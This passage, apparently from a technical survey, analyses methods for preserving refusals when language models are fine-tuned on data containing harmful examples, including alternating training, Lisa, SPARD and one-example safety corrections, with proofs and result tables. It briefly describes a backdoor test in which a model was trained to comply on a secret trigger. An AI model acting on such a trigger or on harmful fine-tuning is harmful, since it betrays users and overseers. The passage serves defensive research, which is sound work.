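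$$L_{\text{pref}} = \log\!\big(1 + e^{\theta/2 + 5}\big), \qquad L_{\text{sft}} = \log\!\big(1 + e^{-\theta/2}\big).$$

The first loss always falls as $\theta$ decreases and the second always falls as $\theta$ increases, so neither phase has a natural stopping point. With equal weights, the best compromise is $\theta = -5$. Starting at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, a preference phase of 4,000 steps moves $\theta$ to about −19, and 4,000 fine-tuning steps then move it to about 8.9. With phases ten times as long, $\theta$ ends at about 13.8, further from the compromise. The written proof covers equal weights, but the example works for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 because the final $\theta$ keeps growing with the length of the phases.

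The theorem establishes only that bad datasets exist, and these two examples oppose each other completely. When Fernando and colleagues looked for similar conflicts in their real data, even the closest pairs of prompts mostly shared sentence structure rather than meaning. Some of these pairs had very different answers, but the evidence of conflict was inconclusive.

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) applied DPO to two objectives in sequence in four settings. The second phase sometimes weakened the first preference, sometimes left it stable and sometimes strengthened it. The outcome depended on how compatible the objectives were, how strong their training signals were and which came first. Average scores could also hide opposite changes in different preference pairs, so a stable average after a task phase doesn't show that the model kept every safe behaviour.

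### Switching at every step

ALRIGHT, the first of two methods that Fernando and colleagues propose, chooses the goal at random before each step. It takes a preference step with probability $\lambda$ and a fine-tuning step otherwise. The average step is then a step on the weighted sum, so the method is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on that sum. In the softmax model, with a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a run of $T$ steps, the expected excess loss of the final model is at most of order

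$$\frac{\log T}{\sqrt{T}} .$$

This expression is 0.092 for ten thousand steps and 0.014 for a million. The guarantee covers the last model, which is the one a developer would normally release, and holds for any $\lambda$. But a minimum of a weighted sum can lie outside the safe set, as the earlier table of penalty weights showed, so the theorem doesn't guarantee safety.

A trainer could avoid alternation by computing the gradients of both objectives at every step. On Llama-3-8B, this took up to 58% longer than training in sequence. It also needs more memory, because standard software builds a separate computational graph (its record of the calculation) for each objective.

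The second method, MAXRIGHT, trains on whichever goal is doing worse. It measures how far each loss is above the best value reached by training on that goal alone, multiplies the two differences by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and takes a step on the goal with the larger result. The single-goal runs require extra computation, but a trainer can reuse their results for different values of $\lambda$.

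The Llama-3-8B experiments used LoRA to train on general instructions and on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The win rate is the share of the model's answers that GPT-4-Turbo preferred to reference answers from the preference data. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. For sequential training, the three win-rate columns show different ways of dividing four passes between the stages.

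| Method | Win rate, $\lambda = 0.25$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.75$ | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one phase per goal | 57.19% | 65.62% | 59.38% | 72.68–73.18% |
| both gradients together | 81.88% | 84.22% | 88.42% | 72.29–73.45% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.28% | 85.78% | 87.34% | 72.65–75.50% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.56% | 86.09% | 83.75% | 72.35–74.24% |

ALRIGHT raised the win rate by 20 to 31 percentage points compared with sequential training. The differences on MMLU were small, and at some settings the sequential model scored higher than one of the alternating ones.

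Forgetting doesn't fully explain the gain in win rate. Preference training came last in the Llama runs, so forgetting should have worked in its favour. The judge may also have rewarded general answer quality, which depends on both stages. The results for Pythia-1B, a smaller model, fit the theory better. Its final version favoured whichever goal came last, and when that was fine-tuning, it did so even if the preference phase before it was five times as long. These tests show that frequent switching can balance two goals, but they don't show that it keeps a model safe, because none of them measured refusals of harmful requests.

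Frequent switching also requires recent measurements. To save time, MAXRIGHT can evaluate both losses only every $k$ steps. Between evaluations, it updates the stored loss only for the goal being trained. Pythia-1B stayed close to the intended balance with $k = 1$, but with $k = 1{,}000$ its losses oscillated strongly and it drifted away from the point where both are low. The stored value doesn't reflect increases in the neglected loss, so the method switches too late, much like a penalty multiplier that reacts to past violations.

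### Long phases and harmful data

Huang and colleagues developed Lisa in 2024 for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. They first trained the non-chat version of Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safe examples. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from SST-2, a dataset for classifying sentences as positive or negative.

The baseline cycles between safety steps and task steps without limiting how far the parameters move. The harmful score is the percentage of attacks that succeed, as judged by a moderation model.

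| Safety steps per cycle | Task steps per cycle | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 34.0 |
| 900 | 100 | 37.3 |
| 700 | 300 | 42.2 |
| 500 | 500 | 46.0 |
| 300 | 700 | 46.4 |
| 100 | 900 | 48.4 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 51.6 |

Task training without safety steps raised the score by 17.6 points. Equal phases prevented about a third of that rise, and the schedule with only 100 safety steps prevented less than a fifth. The protection also weakened as the share of harmful data grew. Huang and colleagues found that equal phases improved on plain fine-tuning by 7.4 points when 5% of the data was harmful, but by only 2.1 points when 40% was.

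The researchers attribute the weak protection to excess drift. Drift is the distance between the parameters at the end of one phase and at the end of the next. The schedule with 900 safety steps had the least drift and the lowest safety loss, and the gradient of the summed losses came close to zero. But 900 safety steps also give safety more weight, as the cycle formula for plain gradient phases shows, so this comparison doesn't prove that drift causes the weak protection.

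### The proximal term

Lisa adds a proximal term to each phase. If $\tilde\theta$ marks the parameters after a safety phase and $\theta$ the parameters after a task phase, one cycle is

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{w}\; L_{\text{safe}}(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - \theta_t \rVert^2,$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{w}\; L_{\text{task}}(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - \tilde\theta_{t+1} \rVert^2 .$$

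The penalty, whose strength is $\rho$, pulls the parameters back toward the last checkpoint, and pulls harder the further they move away. In practice each phase runs for a fixed number of optimiser steps, by default 100 for safety and 900 for the task, whether or not it reaches the minimum. Lisa took about 8% longer than plain fine-tuning and used about 3 GB more memory, partly to store the checkpoint.

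Huang and colleagues averaged the SST-2 results over five datasets, in which between 0% and 30% of the examples were harmful.

| Method | Average harmful score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| plain fine-tuning | 48.28 | 95.32% |
| two phases, no proximal term | 46.12 | 95.18% |
| safety examples mixed into the task data | 43.28 | 95.34% |
| Lisa | 39.58 | 94.75% |
| proximal term only, no safety data | 32.46 | 87.02% |

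Mixing in safety examples worked better than alternating long phases without a proximal term. Lisa did better than both, although it made no difference when the data contained no harmful examples. The proximal term alone gave the safest model but lowered accuracy by about 8 points, because the term then held the parameters near the original aligned model. In Lisa, the point that the term pulls the parameters towards moves after each phase. The safety gain therefore seems to come mainly from limiting how far the parameters move, while the alternation lets the model learn the task despite that limit.

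Accuracy fell more on harder tasks. On GSM8K, Lisa cut Llama-2-7B's harmful score from 52.3 to 36.8, but accuracy fell from 22.1% to 17.9%. OPT-2.7B's accuracy fell from 6.6% to 2.4%, but Mistral-7B became safer and its accuracy rose from 24.3% to 28.0%.

Filtering the data did about as well as Lisa. Plain fine-tuning gave an average harmful score of 39.08 on datasets that had 10% to 100% harmful examples before a moderation model removed the ones it flagged. Lisa scored 39.92 on the unfiltered data, and combining Lisa with filtering gave 34.18. This comparison may favour the filter, because the same moderation model also scored the answers.

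A stronger proximal term generally gave a safer model, at a small cost in SST-2 accuracy.

| $\rho$ | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0 | 95.41% |
| 0.01 | 50.0 | 95.87% |
| 0.1 | 47.4 | 96.33% |
| 0.5 | 41.7 | 95.87% |
| 1 | 40.9 | 95.07% |
| 5 | 37.1 | 94.61% |
| 10 | 36.3 | 94.50% |

The differences at the top of this table are probably noise, since runs with the same default schedule and no proximal term scored 48.4 in one experiment and 49.0 in another.

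### What Lisa's theorem proves

The convergence theorem requires $\rho > L$, where $L$ is the smoothness constant of the two losses (written $\beta$ earlier). It also assumes the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, that some subsequence of the checkpoints converges, and that each phase ends exactly where the gradient of its penalised loss is zero. This last condition gives two equations:

$$\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\tilde\theta_{t+1}) + \rho(\tilde\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t) = 0, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{task}}(\theta_{t+1}) + \rho(\theta_{t+1} - \tilde\theta_{t+1}) = 0 .$$

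Adding them removes $\tilde\theta_{t+1}$ from the penalty terms and leaves

$$\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\tilde\theta_{t+1}) + \nabla L_{\text{task}}(\theta_{t+1}) = -\rho(\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t) .$$

To show that the right side shrinks to zero, the proof follows the quantity

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\tilde\theta) + L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta \rVert^2 .$$

Each cycle lowers this quantity by at least $(\rho - L)/2$ times the sum of the squared distance between successive safety checkpoints and the squared distance between successive task checkpoints. Since the quantity is bounded below, both distances tend to zero. In the limit, the safety gradient at $\tilde\theta^*$ and the task gradient at $\theta^*$ sum to zero.

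Huang and colleagues describe this limit as a stationary point of the summed losses, but that requires both gradients to be taken at the same parameters, and their proof takes them at two different checkpoints. The first equation gives $\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\tilde\theta^*) = \rho(\theta^* - \tilde\theta^*)$. If the two checkpoints were the same, both the safety gradient and the task gradient would be zero there. So Lisa keeps alternating between two different models unless the run reaches a point that is stationary for each loss separately.

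The earlier example with losses $x^2/2$ for safety and $(x-1)^2/2$ for the task makes this concrete. The sum of the losses is lowest at $1/2$, but Lisa converges to

$$\tilde x = \frac{\rho}{1+2\rho} \;\text{ after safety}, \qquad x = \frac{1+\rho}{1+2\rho} \;\text{ after the task},$$

and each cycle multiplies the remaining error by $\rho^2/(1+\rho)^2$.

| $\rho$ | $x$ after safety | $x$ after task | Cycles to cut the error a thousandfold |
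|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.917 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.476 | 0.524 | 37 |
| 100 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 348 |

At $\rho = 1$ the gradients are $1/3$ and $-1/3$, so they cancel, as in the theorem, but neither checkpoint is the joint minimum. Lisa's cycle ends with the task phase, so a trainer who releases the checkpoint from the end of a cycle gets a safety loss of 0.22, compared with 0.06 one phase earlier.

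A larger $\rho$ brings the checkpoints together but slows training, which makes the results for different values of $\rho$ harder to interpret. A run of 20,000 steps contains 20 of Lisa's default cycles. In the example, 20 cycles at $\rho = 100$ take the parameter from 0 to only 0.165, about a third of the way to its limit. Such a model is safe mainly because its parameters have hardly changed. Lower harmful scores at high $\rho$ could therefore reflect either a better balance between the goals or less training on the harmful data.

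The condition $\rho > L$ is sufficient for the proof but not always necessary for convergence. In the example, $L = 1$ and every positive $\rho$ gives convergence. Huang and colleagues argue that a large enough proximal term is necessary because their error bound becomes infinite as $\rho$ approaches $L$, but an infinite bound doesn't imply that training fails. The condition matters more for nonconvex losses, where it makes each penalised loss convex, so that each phase has a single minimum. The experiments don't match the theorem closely, since 100 steps of AdamW, a variant of Adam, need not reach that minimum.

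### An older theory of proximal steps

A proximal step minimises a function plus a penalty on the squared distance from the current point, so an exact Lisa cycle is two proximal steps in a row. For convex functions, Wang and Bauschke (2010) report in *Compositions and Averages of Two Resolvents* that if a full cycle leaves some point unchanged, the iterates converge to such a point from any start. Otherwise, they grow without limit.

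For convex losses, the two limiting checkpoints together minimise

$$L_{\text{safe}}(u) + L_{\text{task}}(v) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert u - v \rVert^2 .$$

This problem keeps two copies of the parameters and penalises the distance between them. It becomes the ordinary joint problem only as $\rho$ grows without limit. It may have many solutions, but $v - u$ is the same in all of them, so restarting training can't bring the checkpoints closer.

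Alternating projections are the special case in which each loss is zero inside a set and infinite outside it. Each proximal step is then the projection onto that loss's set, and the fixed difference between the checkpoints is the shortest displacement from one set to the other. Lisa's two checkpoints therefore correspond to the nearest pair of points that alternating projections reach when the goals are incompatible.

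Wang and Bauschke also show that the midpoint of the checkpoints minimises the sum of two smoothed losses, where smoothing flattens sharp curves more than gentle ones. In the example above, the midpoint is $1/2$ for every $\rho$, which is the joint minimum. If the task loss is five times as steep, the joint minimum moves to 0.83, but at $\rho = 1$ the checkpoints are 0.45 and 0.91 and their midpoint is 0.68. Averaging therefore shifts the result from the joint minimum towards the goal with the flatter loss.

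*The Asymptotic Behavior of the Composition of Firmly Nonexpansive Mappings* (2014) derives explicit rates at which the iterates stop moving, and notes that the process can tolerate errors in individual steps. But these results assume convex functions, so for a language model they apply at best near a solution.

### One correction at the end

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to repeated alternation in *Safety at One Shot*. They fine-tuned models without any protection and then trained them on a single safety example, which paired a question about bypassing security checks with a short refusal. The correction ran for ten passes at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The table gives attack success rates on 330 harmful requests.

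| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The models kept their task performance after the correction. When the harmful examples were mixed with GSM8K, Llama's accuracy was 84.7% both before and after the correction. Across three tasks and three models, performance in these mixed runs fell by at most 0.2 points. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the correction took one or two minutes of GPU time and removed all successful attacks, whereas Lisa left 12.0% in the same comparison.

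Zhang and colleagues also tried to defeat the correction. Using 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100 made little difference. In one test, the fine-tuning data paired the exact question from the safety example with a harmful answer, and the correction still brought Llama from 95.8% to zero. In another, the model was trained to comply whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. The correction reduced successful attacks with the trigger from 92.7% to zero for Llama, and from 82.4% to 18.2% for Mistral.

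How well the correction works depends on the example used. After harmful fine-tuning, correcting Llama-2-7B-Chat with a refusal of a general question such as "How can I cause damage?" reduced the attack success rate to at most 0.3%. The rate was 16.4% with a refusal about malware and 15.2% with one about financial advice. The main experiments used an algorithm to select the example from 256 candidates. The algorithm's objective includes both harmful and task data, so finding the example can take much more data than the correction itself.

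Adding more safety examples improved safety only slightly and noticeably reduced task performance. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied the main directions of the safety gradient directly to the weights, with an adjustable strength. Below a strength of about 0.8, many attacks still succeeded, and above 1.2 the model began to refuse harmless requests.

### Why one example might be enough

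Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the low rank of the safety gradient, meaning that a few directions account for most of it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 20 directions per weight matrix accounted for 92% of the gradient's energy, the sum of its squared singular values. Low rank alone is weak evidence, because one example's gradient in a weight matrix can't have a higher rank than the example has tokens. The overlap between examples is more informative. The directions from a single general refusal overlapped with those from the whole set of candidates by 0.75 to 0.94 (on a scale from 0 to 1), depending on the model and the example. If many refusals push the parameters in similar directions, training on one can improve the others.

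Their convergence proof adds less than it seems to. It assumes that the curvature of the safety loss $F$ is at most $\ell$ in any direction and has effective rank at most $r$, where effective rank is the total curvature divided by the largest. It also assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

$$\tfrac12 \lVert \nabla F(\theta) \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \mu\,\big(F(\theta) - F^*\big),$$

which makes the gradient large whenever the loss is far above its lowest value $F^*$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ then lowers the loss by at least $(\eta - \eta^2 \ell r/2)\lVert \nabla F \rVert^2$. For $\eta \le 1/(\ell r)$, every step multiplies the excess loss by at most $1 - \mu\eta$, so reaching an excess of $\varepsilon$ takes about

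$$\frac{r\,\ell}{\mu} \log \frac{F(\theta_0) - F^*}{\varepsilon}$$

steps, whatever the number of parameters. However, the standard argument needs no assumption about rank. It bounds the curvature along the gradient by $\ell$ instead of $\ell r$, which allows a larger learning rate and removes the factor $r$ from the number of steps. Low rank therefore doesn't explain the speed of the correction in this proof. The theorem also covers only the loss in training, here the loss on one refusal. It says nothing about the task loss or other harmful requests, so the evidence on both has to come from the experiments.

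The earlier explanation, that fine-tuning overrides refusals without erasing them, may be better. Guo and colleagues also found that starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style opening halved the attack success rate without changing any parameters, which supports this explanation. It would also explain why Mistral returned to roughly its original safety but still answered 16.4% of the harmful requests.

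This also makes the findings easier to reconcile with Lisa's results. Lisa's experiments began with a base model that still had a harmful score of about 34 after safety training, so there was less safety to recover. Zhang and colleagues started from chat models that their developers had already aligned.

The lower bound for training in sequence doesn't contradict them either. It relies on two directly opposed examples and a final phase as long as the first, whereas this correction is very short and the two goals may hardly interfere. If the solutions for the task and for safety each form a line, projecting a model that fits the task onto the safety line creates a task error equal to the length of the correction times the cosine of the angle between the lines. At 80 degrees, the error is only 17% of the correction's length.

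These tests end with the correction, so they don't show how long its effect lasts. If training continues, the next task phase can remove the refusals again, and the trainer will have to repeat the correction. A provider can make sure that a correction comes last if it fine-tunes the model once and keeps control of the weights, but if a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run another task phase.

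## Does projecting after every task step protect a model?

SPARD corrects the model after every task step and is meant to preserve refusals throughout training, though a single correction afterward can also restore them. In the original experiments, far fewer attacks succeeded with SPARD than with Lisa, and the models still learned the task. Another group later re-ran SPARD and found a much smaller benefit. The correction in these experiments is also weaker than a projection, because a cap limits its size.

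### The algorithm

SPARD addresses the constrained problem, with $\tau$ as the limit on the safety loss. Each iteration has four steps.

1. Sample a batch of task data and take a task step, which gives $\theta^+$.
2. Sample a batch of safe examples and measure their loss $\ell$ at $\theta^+$.
3. If $\ell \le \tau$, keep $\theta^+$ and start the next iteration.
4. Otherwise, compute the gradient $g$ of the sampled safety loss and correct the parameters:

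$$\theta \leftarrow \theta^+ - \alpha g, \qquad \alpha = \min\left\{\frac{\ell - \tau}{\lVert g \rVert^2},\ \eta_{\text{safe}}\right\}.$$

Without the cap $\eta_{\text{safe}}$, the correction would be the linearised projection derived earlier. Chen and colleagues set $\tau = 0.2$, used one safe example per check and made the cap equal to the task learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-5}$. If $\ell$ is the average loss per token, as is usual, a loss of 0.2 means the model typically gives a token of the safe answer a probability of about 82%.

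The cap takes effect easily. If the safety loss exceeds its limit by 0.1, the full projection happens only when the gradient is longer than about 45. With a gradient of length 10, the cap allows a twentieth of the full correction. A capped correction is a gradient step on the safety loss, with the same learning rate as the task step.

In the one-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.1, a cap of 0.1 raises the safety loss after each correction from 0.52 to 1.01, about twice the limit.

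### The main results

Chen and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, which they extended with more maths problems, and OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. They added harmful examples equal to 10% of the task data, taken from one of four datasets. Two were BeaverTails and LatHarmful, public collections of harmful requests. The other two were rephrased versions of these, with questions turned into instructions or the reverse. The safe examples made up 3% of the fine-tuning data.

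The table averages the four attacks on GSM8K. SafeGrad removes the part of each task gradient that conflicts with the safety gradient.

| Method | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: accuracy | Llama: attack success | Llama: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | 19.02% | 77.71% | 30.60% | 62.32% |
| plain fine-tuning | 87.93% | 86.77% | 91.36% | 72.27% |
| random safe examples mixed in | 73.59% | 86.28% | 82.01% | 72.21% |
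| Lisa | 19.12% | 78.45% | 24.19% | 65.03% |
| SafeGrad | 30.18% | 85.71% | 71.77% | 64.29% |
| SPARD | 9.45% | 85.77% | 12.09% | 71.23% |

Plain fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy by about 9 points, compared with 8 under SPARD and less than one under Lisa. Lisa's Qwen model stayed about as safe as the original largely because it had hardly learned anything, which fits the earlier evidence about strong proximal terms. Both SPARD models ended up safer than they were before fine-tuning, so the corrections taught new refusals as well as preserving old ones.

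SPARD's advantage over Lisa came from the two BeaverTails attacks, which succeeded against Qwen 10.00% and 12.58% of the time with SPARD, compared with 24.40% and 35.64% with Lisa. The two methods performed about equally on the two LatHarmful attacks. The test was also favourable, since the safe examples, harmful examples and test requests all came from the same four collections.

On OpenBookQA, SPARD cut Qwen's average attack success rate from 40.29% to 14.54% and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. SPARD also worked without LoRA. When Chen and colleagues trained all the weights of SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, attack success was 74.0% with plain fine-tuning, 69.0% with Lisa and 17.4% with SPARD, while accuracy stayed within about 2 points.

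SPARD adds little training time because it checks only one safe example per step. Fine-tuning Qwen on GSM8K took 273.5 minutes with SPARD and 253.0 without it, an increase of 8.1%. SafeGrad increased training time by 54.2%.

### How much comes from the projection?

SPARD also selects its safe examples by relevance and diversity, so the gain could come from better data. Chen and colleagues tested this by mixing the selected examples into plain fine-tuning, and 74.90% of attacks still succeeded. With SPARD's update rule and randomly chosen safe examples, 15.85% succeeded. The update rule therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but it needs suitable data. When the safe examples had little similarity to the task data, 58.82% of attacks succeeded.

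This doesn't prove that projection is what helps. When safe examples make up 3% of the training mix, they contribute about 3% of the average gradient. In SPARD, a capped correction has the same learning rate as a task step, so one safe example that fails its check counts as much as a whole task batch. A fairer comparison would follow every task step with an ordinary gradient step on a safe example, but Chen and colleagues don't report one. The ALRIGHT experiments suggest that frequent switching alone can help a lot.

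Removing SPARD's cap lowered Qwen's attack success rate from 9.45% to 5.03%, but it also lowered accuracy from 85.77% to 81.92%, erasing nearly half of the gain from fine-tuning. The cap must therefore have been active often enough to affect the results. It also controls the balance between safety and capability, so a trainer may have to tune it much like the penalty weight that SPARD was designed to avoid.

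### Which guarantees hold

Chen and colleagues say the projection guarantees feasibility to first order. An uncapped correction does guarantee this, but only for the safe example that triggered it. They state in an appendix that they offer no global convergence guarantee for the safety constraint.

Checking one example at a time changes the constraint as well as adding noise. Suppose nine in ten safe examples have a loss of 0.1 and the tenth has a loss of 2. The average is 0.29, above the limit of 0.2, but nine checks in ten pass. If the tenth has a loss of 1 instead, the average is 0.19, which satisfies the constraint, but one check in ten still triggers a correction. Corrections stop only when every example has a loss of 0.2 or less. SPARD therefore targets a smaller region than the safe set in its optimisation problem.

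If we treat each safe example as a separate constraint, SPARD nearly matches the earlier method that corrects for one randomly chosen constraint at a time. But that method's convergence proof requires convex losses and full corrections, so it doesn't cover SPARD, which trains a deep network and caps its corrections. The experiments also used AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter, instead of the plain gradient steps in the written algorithm.

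Chen and colleagues argue that the method corrects itself, because any violation that remains after one step triggers another correction at the next. In the one-parameter model, the repeated corrections stop the violation from growing but don't remove it, because each task step undoes the capped correction.

The pseudocode runs until convergence, but the experiments stopped after ten passes over GSM8K or three over OpenBookQA. Every iteration ends with the safety check, so the last task step is always checked, but on only one example. A trainer would have to measure the released model's loss on the whole safety dataset to find out whether it satisfies the constraint.

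### A re-run with weaker results

In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared SPARD with other defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained all the model's weights on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from GSM8K, and used a moderation model to judge the responses. Their own method penalises attention patterns that they associate with learning harmful answers.

| Method | Harmful score | Accuracy |
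|---|---|---|
| plain fine-tuning | 27.6 | 64.7% |
| SPARD | 20.6 | 68.2% |
| SafeGrad | 18.5 | 65.3% |
| AsFT | 16.1 | 68.2% |
| Lisa | 14.8 | 69.5% |
| Surgery | 8.9 | 68.5% |

SPARD also reduced harm here, but it came last among these defences, and Lisa did better on both measures. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, SPARD scored 30.00, slightly worse than plain fine-tuning at 28.75.

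The attack did much less damage in this experiment than in the original one, so there was less for a correction to repair. The model, the judge and the amount of data also differed. Training all the weights is unlikely to fully explain the result, since SPARD worked well on the smaller SmolLM2 model when all its weights were trained. The researchers also had a stake in the comparison, because they were testing their own method and one of them had led the development of Lisa. Still, the re-run makes it hard to treat the original ranking as settled.

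SPARD's harmful score also depended strongly on the learning rate.

| Learning rate | Plain fine-tuning | SPARD |
|---|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 27.6 | 20.6 |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 43.2 | 41.4 |

The theory predicts larger violations with larger steps, but the highest learning rate was unsuitable for this model even with plain fine-tuning, which reduced accuracy to 8.7%. The last row therefore mostly shows that SPARD can't fix a run that is already failing.

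### Using the gradient from before the task step

SPARD linearises the safety loss after the task step. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, linearise their constraint before it. If $h(\theta) \le 0$ is the constraint, they choose the direction $d$ closest to the ordinary task direction that satisfies

$$\nabla h(\theta) \cdot d \;\le\; -\kappa\, h(\theta).$$

The parameters then move by $\eta d$. In the experiments, $\kappa$ is the inverse of the learning rate, so multiplying the inequality by $\eta$ gives $h(\theta) + \nabla h(\theta) \cdot (\eta d) \le 0$. The method therefore takes a task step and projects the result onto the half-space defined at the old parameters. PCPO places its half-space in the same way, and this placement avoids the permanent violation in the one-parameter model.

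Their constraint is meant to limit how many safe examples get worse. At most 5% of them may have a loss more than 0.1 above that of the aligned model. Counting examples gives no useful gradient, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with the average of

$$\max\{1 + 10(\Delta_i - 0.1),\, 0\} = \max\{10\Delta_i,\, 0\},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the rise in loss on example $i$. Requiring this average to be at most 0.05 is the same as requiring the average rise to be at most 0.005, with no credit for examples that improve. This is much stricter than the original condition. It prevents improvements on easy examples from hiding failures on others, as they can under a limit on the average loss.

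In their main tests, half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. These are the results for Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K.

| Method | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| aligned model before fine-tuning | 35.0 | 17.0% |
| plain fine-tuning | 63.7 | 63.3% |
| Lisa | 53.2 | 29.0% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5 | 54.2% |
| AsFT | 34.8 | 13.8% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 36.0 | 26.7% |

The method kept the model about as safe as it had been, but achieved only about a fifth of the accuracy gain from plain fine-tuning. The shortfall was much smaller on SST-2, where the method reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.3% for plain fine-tuning.

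The constraint preserves whatever level of safety the aligned model has. Entesari and Fazlyab's aligned version of Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful score of 78.6 before protected fine-tuning on GSM8K and 79.4 after it. They prove that training cannot leave the safe set if it follows a continuous path with exact gradients. The guarantee does not hold with small batches, so they suggest tightening the constraint slightly to compensate. Computing the extra gradient at every step roughly doubles the training time.

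### Correcting less often

*ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects the model every $K$ task steps. A safety classifier scores the model's answers to harmful requests, and the correction moves each weight matrix a fixed distance in a few directions that raise the score fastest. The method makes this correction even if the model is already safe. Between corrections, it shrinks the parts of each task update that would lower the score.

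They tried several intervals on four models. The table shows averages for GSM8K.

| Task steps between corrections | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.3% | 90.2% |
| 8 | 5.8% | 90.9% |
| 16 | 7.3% | 92.0% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 92.1% |

More frequent corrections made the models safer but less accurate. This result doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because each correction has a fixed length, so correcting more often also adds more safety training. After 16 task steps, the main part of the safety gradient still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its earlier value in every combination of model and task. A trainer may therefore be able to reuse a safety gradient for several steps, which would reduce the computation needed for projection.

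The ASCENT experiments by Qi and colleagues used ordinary task data, so they don't show how well the method withstands harmful examples. The theorems prove that each update is the best under a linear approximation, but they don't establish whether training converges.

### Projecting onto a fixed set

Some newer defences avoid the approximation by choosing a set with a simple shape before training starts. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) introduces WSR-Tune, which rotates the coordinates of the weights and freezes the 10% of coefficients that matter most for safety. This is an exact projection onto a flat set, so the constraint always holds. After Llama-2-7B-Chat had trained on GSM8K, the attack success rate averaged 6.90%, compared with 20.78% for plain fine-tuning, and accuracy fell from 41.17% to 38.99%. Freezing important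 weights without the rotation gave an attack success rate of 9.17%, so the rotation helped modestly. The task data contained no deliberate attack, and the comparison did not include SPARD.

But staying in such a set does not guarantee safety. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, 2026) project updates onto directions that barely change a layer's output on known harmful requests. They also penalise changes in the model's internal features, because a layer with protected weights can still behave differently if earlier layers send it different inputs. On SST-2, their method gave Llama-2-7B a harmful score of 10.50 with 5% harmful data and 30.78 with 50%, compared with 72.70 and 82.02 for plain fine-tuning.

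SaLoRA, an earlier method with a fixed safety subspace, gave much less protection in tests reported by *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). With 5% harmful data, attacks succeeded 84% of the time on a Llama model and 88% on a Qwen model, compared with 94–96% for ordinary LoRA.

A simpler choice is to keep the parameters within a fixed distance of the aligned model's. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports a test in which a model was trained on harmful examples under a strict distance limit. Between steps 60 and 600, its distance from the aligned model fell only from 0.90 to 0.88, but its harmful score rose from 8 to 73.

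## Can the update be projected instead of the parameters?

A trainer can also change an update before applying it, instead of correcting the parameters afterwards. The usual method removes the part of the task gradient that would raise the safety loss. It needs no threshold or safe set, but it controls only the direction of each update, not where the parameters end up.

### Removing the conflicting part

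The task gradient $g_{\text{task}}$ and the safety gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$ conflict if their inner product is negative, because a small task step then raises the safety loss. In that case the trainer replaces the task gradient with

$$g'_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}} .$$

When the task and safety gradients conflict, projection makes the task gradient perpendicular to the safety gradient, so a small step along the projected gradient leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. Otherwise, the task gradient stays as it is.

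*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced this rule as PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients. PCGrad treats the goals equally, so it also removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient and then adds the two resulting gradients.

Suppose the task gradient is $(6, 2)$ and the safety gradient is $(-1, 1)$. Their inner product is −4, and the formula turns the task gradient into $(4, 4)$. The table gives the first-order changes in the losses at a learning rate of 0.01.

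| Gradient used for the step | Value | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| task gradient | (6, 2) | −0.40 | +0.040 |
| sum of both gradients | (5, 3) | −0.36 | +0.020 |
| projected task gradient | (4, 4) | −0.32 | 0 |
| PCGrad | (3.6, 5.2) | −0.32 | −0.016 |
| projected task gradient plus safety gradient | (3, 5) | −0.28 | −0.020 |

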